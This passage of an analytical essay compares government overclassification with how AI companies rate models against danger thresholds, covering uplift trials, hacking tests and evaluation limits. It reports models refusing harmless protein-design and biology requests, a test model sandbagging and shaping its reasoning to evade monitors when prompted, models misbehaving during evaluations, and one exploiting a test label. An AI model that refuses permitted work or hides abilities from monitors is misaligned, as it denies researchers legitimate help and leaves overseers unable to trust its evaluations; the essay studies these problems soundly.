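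Aftergood's objection is right about the 70% figure, because a perfectly labelled document can still be needlessly secret. It is a little unfair to the other findings, which include faults of substance. In one of the inspector general's examples, a template automatically marked a report Secret when its entire content was that there was "nothing significant to report". In another, someone had classified an analysis of a publicly available report on corruption without citing any authority. Still, the reviewers accepted the official conditions for classification and did not ask whether those conditions allow too much secrecy.

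Among the 13 agencies in CIGIE's summary, five inspectors general found overclassification in 2013 and three found it in 2016. These figures do not measure how much each agency overclassified, and nobody has measured the rate across the government. The claim of 50% to 90% is a guess that could be too high or, for some offices, roughly right.

### Why the errors happen

A vague entry leaves the level to the user, as the careless entry for Heron did, so different people may choose different levels. The 2022 audit found that 34 of the 43 guides failed to identify levels, which suggests that Pentagon staff often have to choose for themselves.

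**Copying from old documents.** Copying spreads mistakes most easily when the source lacks portion markings, the labels that show each paragraph's classification level. Suppose a report on Heron is Secret because one paragraph describes an unrepaired fault. If the paragraph on launch times has no label, an analyst who copies a launch time from it may well mark that time Secret too. In 2013, 68% of the classifiers who responded to the Pentagon's inspector general had concerns about whether portion markings were used consistently. Some documents in that review still cited an executive order that the Obama administration had replaced in 2009, which suggests that the writers were reusing old text or guidance.

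**Conflicting guides.** In the 2022 audit, officials had not checked 38 of the 43 guides against existing guidance. The inspector general partly blamed the central repository, which had no naming and numbering rules to help officials find the relevant guides. GAO had described a similar problem 16 years earlier, when the repository had more than 4,000 index entries for an estimated 1,400 guides. At that time, 17 Pentagon organisations reported having a combined total of more than 2,200 guides. The repository's staff could not tell GAO which ones were missing.

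Most of the classifiers who had seen the same information marked at different levels chose the higher level for their own documents, although the executive order calls for the lower one in doubtful cases. A marking that is too high can then spread, because each new document can become a source for others. An analyst who finds Heron's endurance marked Confidential in one report and Secret in another may choose Secret, and the next writer may see only the analyst's memo and not know that the reports conflicted.

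**Haste and default settings.** The evidence for time pressure is indirect, but people who send many messages a day on a secure network are unlikely to open a guide for each one. In 2013 the inspector general found that email tools often let users accept a default marking without considering whether it fitted the message. The Pentagon planned to remove the defaults and make users choose. CIGIE also reported inaccurate and outdated marking tools at other agencies. ISOO still recommends such tools because they help people fill in the required labels correctly.

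The Pentagon is now trying more automation. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in October that a department memo attributed "dysfunction" in classification to outdated procedures. Software could apply clear rules faster and more consistently than busy staff. But if a guide gives no classification level, or two guides conflict, the software has no correct answer to apply, and it could repeat a wrong one much faster than people do.

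**Weak training.** GAO found in 2006 that courses at eight of 19 Pentagon organisations did not cover basic principles, such as the difference between original and derivative classification. Between 2013 and 2016, the number of inspectors general with concerns about training for derivative classifiers fell from nine to three, but the number who found problems in derivative classification fell only from 13 to 11. Weak training is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of these problems. In fiscal 2024, the agency that ISOO praised most highly combined thorough in-person training with meticulous guides and a searchable database of security documents.

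**Uneven penalties.** Officials can face punishment for disclosing secrets or for classifying information in violation of the rules. But none of the 13 inspectors general in CIGIE's summary reported a sanction for a bad classification decision in 2013 or 2016, and none found a reward for accurate classification.

The Pentagon did more to discourage leaks. In June 2013, as part of a wider effort to prevent unauthorised disclosures, it told its organisations to include the protection of classified information in staff appraisals. The DoD Inspector General's *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2016) reported that 82% of 1,988 derivative classifiers said security was a critical element of their appraisals. Such appraisals could in principle penalise excessive marking too. But an employee who has heard of colleagues losing their clearances for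 a leak, and never of anyone being penalised for marking something Secret unnecessarily, has a good reason to over-classify.

In 1997, a bipartisan commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan looked beyond individual incentives and found an entrenched "culture of secrecy", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. It proposed a law allowing officials to classify records only if there was a demonstrable need. The institute says Congress largely ignored the recommendation. If the commission was right, clearer entries would reduce inconsistency but might do less about unjustified secrecy, because officials would still decide what to put in the guides.

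### Whether some excess is worth accepting

An official who is unsure how to classify a document may reasonably overclassify it, because that mistake can be corrected. The government can later release a document that turns out to be harmless, but it cannot take back a secret that an adversary has learned. The inspector general described classifiers who chose the higher of two levels as taking a "better-safe-than-sorry approach".

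The defence's assumption that too much secrecy does little harm to safety conflicts with the findings of the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. In a passage that CIGIE quotes, the commission found that overclassification "interferes with accurate, actionable, and timely information sharing". An officer who lacks the clearance to read a warning cannot act on it. ISOO's director similarly testified to Congress in 2004 that too much classification impedes sharing, while too little can give adversaries information to harm the country.

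Excessive classification may also encourage leaks. Aftergood pointed out that Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who were responsible for the largest breaches in the Pentagon's history at the time, both believed that the government had wrongly withheld the information they released, and both cited this as a motive. People who break the law have a reason to describe their motives favourably, so these statements are weak evidence by themselves. Aftergood wanted the inspector general to find out whether other staff shared the belief and whether it was ever justified.

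Erring towards secrecy is easiest to defend when a fact could plausibly do serious damage and officials cannot yet tell how much. Many of the errors inspectors found did not involve that uncertainty. For example, an empty report marked Secret by its template contains no facts that could do damage, and leaving out a source list does not make a document safer.

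## How companies decide that a model has crossed a threshold

A derivative classifier copies a decision that someone else has made. An AI company has to make a new decision for each model, because the last model's rating does not show what the next one can do. The company has usually written the threshold itself. It also makes far fewer decisions than derivative classifiers, who make millions, since rating six models a year in three areas takes only 18 determinations.

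A company makes so few of these decisions that it can spend weeks on each one, so it has little excuse for the haste and careless copying that inspectors found in government offices. Its main difficulty is getting direct evidence. It can't let people build a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps them, so it tests something safer and draws conclusions from the result.

### From test to decision

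In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with a system card, a report on the models' abilities and risks. The card describes two kinds of test that Anthropic uses to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Most are rule-out tests, which cover something that a dangerous model would have to be able to do, so a model that fails is below the threshold. The others are rule-in tests, which are meant to show that a model has crossed it. They require reliable success on harder tasks and usually involve human volunteers.

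When a model passes a rule-out test, the company loses one reason to think the model is safe, but the result doesn't show that the model is dangerous. A company that relies on these tests will eventually have a model that it can't confidently argue is either safe or dangerous.

The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do. A model that refuses a question about pathogens gets no credit for that question, even if it could have answered. Anthropic therefore tries to test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards against harmful requests. It also gives the model search and research tools, and studies the model's failed attempts in order to write better prompts.

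OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another approach, which is to count each refusal as a correct answer. On 60 questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past OpenAI's warning line of 80%. The method is deliberately cautious, since the model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong.

Evaluators also need a baseline for each score. Knowledge tests usually compare the model with human experts, while uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who don't. Staff then write up the case for the executives who decide. At Anthropic, these are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on Astra's safeguards, and the company's leaders judged them sufficient for release. Outside firms ran or graded some of the tests at both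 companies but did not make the decision.

### Claude Opus 4 and the uplift trial

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Its most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

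| Group | Average score | Uplift over the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had decided that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, but Anthropic considered this too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

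The trial's small size supports that caution. If the averages for the Opus 4 and internet-only groups were both off by their full stated margins, in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). That range includes both lines.

With this control group, the trial could show that a model had not crossed the threshold or give an inconclusive result, but it could not show that a model had crossed. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even a group that wrote perfect plans would have shown an uplift of only 4 times, which is below the upper line. Anthropic offered an alternative measure, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, no model could have reached it either, because the largest possible gain was 0.75.

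Anthropic's other tests gave mixed results. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out a dangerous capability and a score above 80% as confirming it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, with five attempts at each. It beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the cutoff of 27 and one fewer than an older model.

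Sonnet 4's trial result of 1.70 makes the case for leaving it at the lower level look stronger than it was. The trial used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one. The released model scored 55% and 64% on the virology tasks, in the middle band that calls for further evaluation. Anthropic relied partly on the judgement of Deloitte's specialists, who found Sonnet 4 about as capable as its predecessor and clearly less capable than Opus 4.

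A written plan is also not enough to produce a working weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that text-based trials leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence, and that it did not know how measured uplift translates into the real world. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) discussed this problem three weeks after the release.

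Jared Kaplan gave a firmer account of the trial in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, describing Opus 4's performance as "significantly greater" than that of Google search and earlier models. His account is compatible with the precautionary decision, because a model can clearly beat a search engine while its developer remains unsure whether the improvement is large enough to matter.

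According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started building the protections before any model required them, because it expected that one soon would. This made it easier to act cautiously when the evidence on Opus 4 was ambiguous, since Anthropic could apply the protections without having to develop them first.

### Biology at OpenAI and warnings at Google DeepMind

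Two months later, in July 2025, OpenAI gave its first precautionary High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a web browser and other software. The company said it lacked definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards anyway. The evidence behind such ratings was thin across the industry. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for the other six companies it covered, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

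By September 2026, OpenAI had wet-lab uplift studies to draw on, but its High rating for GPT-6 Astra in biology was still precautionary. OpenAI ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, and set most of the warning lines at the score of an expert who beats 80% of other experts:

| Test | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct | Warning line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 56% | 63% | 31% |
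| Errors in published lab procedures | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Unwritten know-how | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 48% | 63% | 36% |

Three of the four results exceed the threshold if refusals count as correct. OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests have become too easy to be informative, and says that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds let it act before it faces this kind of doubt. In the spring of 2025 the company found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for helping cyberattackers but not the critical level. It responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. In November 2025 it gave Gemini 3 Pro the same cybersecurity rating.

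An alert is more informative than "not crossed" because outsiders learn from it that the company expects to be close to the critical level. But it also postpones the question of whether a model has reached that level. Successive models can stay between the alert and the critical level for a long time, and the public cannot tell from the rating how close the latest one is to the critical level.

### Astra and the Critical rating

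On August 7, 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. After more tests, it announced on September 1 that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. This score is weaker evidence than it appears, because Astra's training data may have included the flaws. OpenAI reports that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled one from a later year and used it to break in. The company therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws in the process.

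The evidence that most closely matched the threshold's wording came from laboratory attacks on real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, then supervised for safety but offered no ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the defences in the public version, so they asked Astra to try the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

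Results from the security company Irregular are harder to reconcile with the word "hardened". In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, roughly two to four times the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category, Elite. According to OpenAI, Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

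One route to Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI described two such successes by its own testers, and Irregular recorded others against browsers, phones and cloud databases that were presumably less well protected. OpenAI had to judge whether these amounted to "many" hardened systems, and it chose the cautious reading. Someone applying Irregular's standard of "fully hardened" could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

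Stronger support came three months later. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest so far. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that specialists reviewed the network's security design and that nobody deliberately planted a way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run without human help, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This result is relevant to the other way a model can reach Critical, which is to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

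GPT-6.2 Astra, the version OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. At 95% confidence, that implies a true success rate of at least about 78% under the same conditions. But those conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

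Switching off the safeguards was the right way to test whether the model had crossed the threshold, because a threshold concerns what the model can do. The lack of staff defending the network is a more serious limitation. A company that notices an intruder can cut off the connection, so an undefended network may not count as a "hardened target" in the sense that matters to a hospital or a bank.

### Anthropic's determinations in late 2026

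In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. For novel weapons, it judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of replacing rare experts.

In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of reported incidents rather than a test score. Companies had disclosed that models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, and this left Anthropic less sure of its earlier judgement. A roughly comparable case in classification is a leak that makes officials reconsider what an adversary knows.

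In November, Anthropic again placed its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams of experts used the model for 16 hours. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

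Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that such assessments are "ultimately a function of vibes". The numbers rise with each model, and Anthropic decides whether they have risen enough. He wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. For Opus 4's uplift trial, Anthropic had published cutoffs of 2.8 and 5 times, so readers could see that the model was below the lower one. Without such a cutoff, they cannot tell whether 30 working days would have changed the decision on Mythos 5.2.

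### Whether similar models get similar ratings

Inspectors of classified documents can look for the same fact marked at two different classification levels. The nearest equivalent for AI is a pair of models that performed alike on the same test, but few such pairs exist.

| Models compared | Evidence | Ratings | Is the comparison fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, hacking | 71.4% and 68.6% on the AI Security Institute's hardest tasks | High at OpenAI; no threshold at Anthropic | Yes for ability; the ratings have no common scale |
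| Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, known biological weapons | Uplift of 2.53 and 1.70 times | Treated as crossed; not crossed | Mostly, but with small groups and an early version of Sonnet 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1, known biological weapons | Separate tests by each company | High as a precaution; crossed | Only roughly |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1, novel biological weapons | Predictions from laboratory data; expert judgement | Both below | No |
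| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1, hacking | No shared outside test on Zero Energy yet | Critical; no threshold | No |

The first pair is the clearest example. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported the institute's finding that the two models had similar abilities, and the scores in the table come from Digital Today. OpenAI gave its model a formal rating for these abilities, but Anthropic didn't because it had no level to assign.

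Even without the rating, Anthropic had by September limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations, and blocked some risky cybersecurity work in the version for general use. OpenAI at first restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers. The two companies took similar precautions, but only OpenAI had told the public in advance which ability would trigger them.

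The companies have been fairly consistent on biology. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI adopted precautions within about two months of each other against their models being used to make known biological weapons, and both still apply them. Both judge their latest models to be below the next threshold. This agreement is reassuring, but it would be stronger evidence if the companies had used the same measurements.

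Companies can use the same test but set different cutoffs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used a virology test from SecureBio, a nonprofit, on which experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic set its cutoff for Opus 4 at that average, while OpenAI uses 31%, the score of a much stronger expert. A model that scored 27% would have raised concern at Anthropic but not at OpenAI. The difference no longer affects any decision, because current models score far above both cutoffs.

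Companies also score refusals differently. On that test, Astra got 56% when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong and 63% when it counted them as right. SecureBio excluded the questions that the model refused and got 58% for a pre-release version.

Comparing one company's models over time is not much easier. Anthropic's higher biological threshold in 2025 concerned help for moderately resourced state programmes. Its current one concerns replacing scarce experts, and Anthropic revised it in May 2026. Anthropic says that Opus 4 and Mythos 5.1 were both below the higher threshold, but it measured them against different rules. Deloitte also updated its rubric between two rounds of the uplift trial, so Anthropic had to restate the older model's result before it could compare the two models.

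OpenAI handles part of this problem well. When it introduces a new test, it often runs the previous model on that test too, and it reported results for its retiring biology tests one last time. Readers can therefore see whether Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions, although neither model's score can be compared with scores from 2025.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when models score too high for it to tell them apart. Saturation is a particular problem for rule-out tests, which are useful only while some models fail them. SecureBio's virology test had stopped being useful to Anthropic by May 2025, when Opus 4's predecessor scored above the expert average. In the Astra system card, OpenAI retired two tests it had used to assess High capability in cybersecurity, also because of saturation.

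In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". The company had supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time the trial finished.

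The AI Security Institute has had to keep building harder tests. In April 2026, models still performed differently on its simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By December, the two Astra models were succeeding in every completed run on a much harder network. That network is already nearly useless for comparing versions of Astra, but the institute plans to test other companies' models on it.

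OpenAI has replaced some of its biology tests with ones in which a model predicts unpublished laboratory results, which it cannot have memorised. In one test, the model predicts which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals. In another, it predicts which mutations will appear next as a virus and its bacterial host evolve together. Astra did not reach the warning line on any of the four new tests, and on one it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

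Companies also have trouble deciding what score on a new test should count as the cutoff. OpenAI called this "difficult" for three of these four tests and chose provisional figures after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. None of the tasks involves designing a dangerous pathogen, so even with a perfect score, it would be debatable whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Flaws in a new test can also take time to find. In one test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to pick out working proteins from sets of five without being told how many worked. Some interim versions of the model inferred the number from a label in the test software that included "single_true".

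### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a document, a model might behave differently when it is being inspected. If it can detect that it is in a test, it could perform below its actual ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The company would then rate the model's capabilities too low.

When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being caught. Astra was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of trouble, and less likely to include incriminating material there. These experiments show that Astra can sandbag, but not that it does so unprompted. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

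Sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability it has, casts much more doubt on findings that a model is below a threshold than on findings that it has reached one. It does not undermine OpenAI's finding that Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, because a model cannot fake a working attack on a browser. OpenAI's finding that Astra fell below High in AI self-improvement is more open to doubt. Astra solved 78% of a set of real research bugs, which was below OpenAI's cutoff, but a model that was holding back could have produced the same score.

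OpenAI has concluded that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. Acknowledging this is useful, but it gives executives no figure for how much to discount a low score.

Models score too high on saturated tests to be cleared, and even a low score may not clear a model that could be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Only a positive demonstration avoids both problems, but it is the slowest and most expensive kind of evidence to produce.

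### Abilities that grow after release

OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do, because better prompts, further training, longer runs or new supporting software could bring out more. Astra's browser attack already depended on having web access and being able to direct up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. With fewer copies or less time, Astra might have failed, and OpenAI would then have had weaker evidence of the same ability.

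Anthropic tested Opus 4 on questions about unusual biological engineering. The model averaged 0.45, but its score rose to 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic used the lower figure, reasoning that an attacker couldn't know which answer was right. That was sensible at the time, but a later tool that could check answers would move the model's score towards the higher figure without any change to the model.

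Companies also update models without renaming them. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview doubled the original's success rate on the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed.

Companies can retest a model, but frequent testing lowers the quality of the tests. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024, the company extended this to six months, partly because rushed testers do a worse job of drawing out what a model can do. Google DeepMind deals with the same problem by setting alert thresholds that leave a margin between the first warning and the critical level. A margin helps only if the company can estimate how much a model might improve before the next test, which is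 difficult because new tools can improve a model and nobody can forecast them very well.

### Whether "cannot rule out" has become the normal ground

The main determinations from 2025 and 2026 rest on three different grounds:

| Date | Model and danger | Decision | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, known biological weapons | Treated as crossed | Could not rule it out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, biology | Treated as High | Precaution without definitive evidence |
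| August 2026 | Astra, cybersecurity | Treated as possibly Critical | Could not rule it out |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity | Critical | Positive finding |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, biology | Treated as High | Precaution |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, known weapons | Crossed | Positive finding |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, novel weapons | Not crossed | Judgement "with some uncertainty" |

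Companies have usually first applied a level because they could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI has relied on precaution in biology for more than a year. But companies also apply levels because they have found that a model has the capability. OpenAI went from doubt about Astra's hacking ability to a finding in under four weeks, and Anthropic now says that its model can help with known weapons. Hacking ability is easier to settle because testers can watch a model break into a real program on an isolated machine.

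The last row shows that companies do not always apply the higher level when in doubt. Anthropic treated the threshold as crossed when it was uncertain about Opus 4, but not when it was uncertain about Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons. The evidence may justify the difference, since Opus 4 was near a published line, while the later expert exercise, with Mythos 5.2, produced no plan that graders found feasible.

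Cost may also have played a part, although Anthropic does not give it as a reason. In 2025 it had ASL-3 protections ready and could apply them at what it later called reasonable cost. The protections it recommends to the industry for novel weapons are much more demanding. Outsiders cannot tell the two explanations apart, because neither company has published how much doubt is enough. A US official deciding whether to classify must at least ask whether the doubt is "significant", which is vague but applies to every case.

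Precaution protects the public while evidence is missing, but it is less useful for persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and rival companies to act, but found that its own uncertainty made a weak case. A positive finding such as OpenAI's is more persuasive because the makers of the browser and the operating system could check the flaws that Astra had found.

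## The costs of rating a model too high or too low

When in significant doubt, American officials must decide against secrecy, while AI companies often decide in favour of safeguards. Either default can be sensible, depending on how likely the danger is, how much harm each kind of mistake would cause and who would suffer it.

### Two defaults for doubt

The American rule for doubtful cases has changed from one president to another. Under Jimmy Carter's order, officials with reasonable doubt had to leave information unclassified, or use the lower level if the doubt was between two levels. Ronald Reagan partly reversed this in 1982. His order, *National Security Information*, required officials in reasonable doubt to protect information as if it were classified until an original classification authority decided, within 30 days. Journalists widely described this as a presumption of secrecy.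 The Department of Justice rejected that description, because the information needed protection only until someone resolved the doubt. Bill Clinton's 1995 order barred officials from classifying information when they had significant doubt about the need to. The present order has the same provision and adds that the rule creates no rights a court can enforce.

Reagan's version makes sense because a 30-day delay usually does much less harm than a leak. But officials already lean towards secrecy, which is a good reason for the present rule.

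AI companies' practice resembles Reagan's rule, except that the precaution can last much longer, as it has for OpenAI's models in biology. Companies can justify this by the size of the possible harm and the weakness of their tests. A company that waited for proof that a model could help someone cause an epidemic might not get it until someone had used the model to cause one.

### The break-even probability

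A short calculation shows when precaution is justified. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the loss from a needless restriction, and L the loss from a real danger left unrestricted.

1. Restricting is a mistake only if the danger is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C.
2. Not restricting is a mistake only if the danger is real, so its expected cost is p × L.
3. Restricting is therefore better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + L).

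If a missed danger costs 20 times as much as a needless restriction, the break-even probability is 1/21, or about 5%. But the people who decide may not feel the full cost of either mistake:

| Who decides | C they feel | L they feel | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who weighs everyone's costs | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| A classifier who pays nothing for excess | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| A company that pays for the safeguards but feels a tenth of the harm | 1 | 2 | 33% |

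The classifier restricts everything that carries any risk. The company leaves a model unrestricted at a 20% chance of danger, although the public would want it to act at 5%. The calculation therefore predicts that officials will rate too high and companies too low.

It also suggests a reason for the present rule on classification. The order gives no figure for "significant doubt", but suppose it means that officials should classify information only if damage is more likely than not. That break-even of 50% would be right only if needless secrecy did as much harm as a damaging leak. The rule makes more sense as a way to restrain officials who would otherwise classify information even if damage were very unlikely. A company's willingness to act when it "cannot rule out" danger can offset the opposite tendency, which is to require too high a probability of danger before acting.

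Classifiers err toward secrecy, as predicted, but less often than predicted. Auditors found needless secrecy in only a minority of the documents they reviewed, so overclassifying must have some drawback for classifiers. For instance, a colleague without a clearance can't read a Secret memo. If the classifier gives that inconvenience a weight of 0.1, the break-even rises to 0.1/20.1, or about 0.5%. The Department of Defense also requires that yearly training for original classification authorities cover the penalties for classifying improperly and for failing to protect secrets. However, the inspectors general found that agencies hardly ever punish bad classification decisions.

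### What the calculation assumes

The 20 to 1 ratio is invented, and for a pandemic it could be far higher. If L were 1,000, the public's break-even probability would be 0.1%, and a company that bore a tenth of the harm would wait until the probability reached 1%. The bias would remain, but both figures would be so low that almost any doubt would justify action.

The calculation also leaves out the burden that safeguards place on honest users of a dangerous model. If the company loses C by restricting the model, whether or not the model is dangerous, restricting is better when p × L is greater than C. The public's break-even then rises only from 4.8% to 5%, but the company's rises from 33% to 50%.

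This calculation also assumes that safeguards prevent the whole loss. If they prevent half of it, the public's break-even is 1/11, or about 9%. They may prevent much less if people can get the same help elsewhere. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on biology questions, including 398 that a public model should refuse. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model that anyone can download, answered 379 of them. The test recorded only whether a model gave the requested information, not whether the information was accurate or complete. A company could argue from this result that restricting its own model achieves little, but a more capable model might still give an attacker much more help.

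Finally, the calculation depends on p, which nobody can estimate well. If evaluators think the chance of danger is between 2% and 20%, a break-even of 5% does not settle what to do. The company also has more than two choices, since it can restrict some functions or delay a release while it runs more tests.

### What precaution costs researchers

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, so comparing the two gives an unusually direct view of what a rating changes. In tests by Marshall and colleagues, Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the questions that a public model should refuse, and Sonnet 4 refused 28%. The two models also differ in other ways, but the researchers attribute the pattern across the Claude family to the ASL-3 protections.

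Wrongful refusals were measured with 144 questions that models should answer. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of them, but the most heavily protected Claude models answered between 76% and 89%. The questions those models wrongly refused were mostly on harmless subjects close to dangerous ones. On this evidence, the protections block a large share of hazardous requests and perhaps one or two in ten harmless ones.

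The cost looks much higher for people who design proteins. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three requests. The requests in each set differ only in the target protein, which ranges from a human protein with no known biosecurity concern to a toxin or a protein from a dangerous pathogen.

| Model | Refused, harmless target | Refused, dangerous target |
|---|---|---|
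| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% |

Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6 but no more of those with a dangerous target, because Opus 4.6 already refused them all. If the cost of the safeguards is proportional to the number of harmless requests refused, C rose from 1 to 2.3 and L did not change. That would raise the break-even from 5% to about 10%, so refusing more harmless requests without stopping more dangerous ones weakens the case for safeguards. Grok's results show that a model can refuse most risky requests without refusing many others.

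The requests with dangerous targets also had a legitimate research purpose, so it isn't clear that a model should refuse them all. On a separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests, the Claude models, GPT-5.5 and Grok refused every time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of the time. Someone who thinks biologists should be free to study pathogens could reasonably prefer Gemini's results to Grok's.

The two studies' results sometimes differ sharply. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the harmless design requests but at most about 2% of the harmless questions in BioTIER. This could mean that over-blocking mainly affects design work. But Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, refused 92% of the harmless design requests and, in BioTIER, fewer than 30% of the questions it should have refused. Such a large gap suggests that measured refusal rates also depend on how the researchers accessed the model and scored its replies.

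*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of models and software on longer tasks that involved analysing data files. Of these, 61 were routine tasks based on published research, and 46 were invented tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

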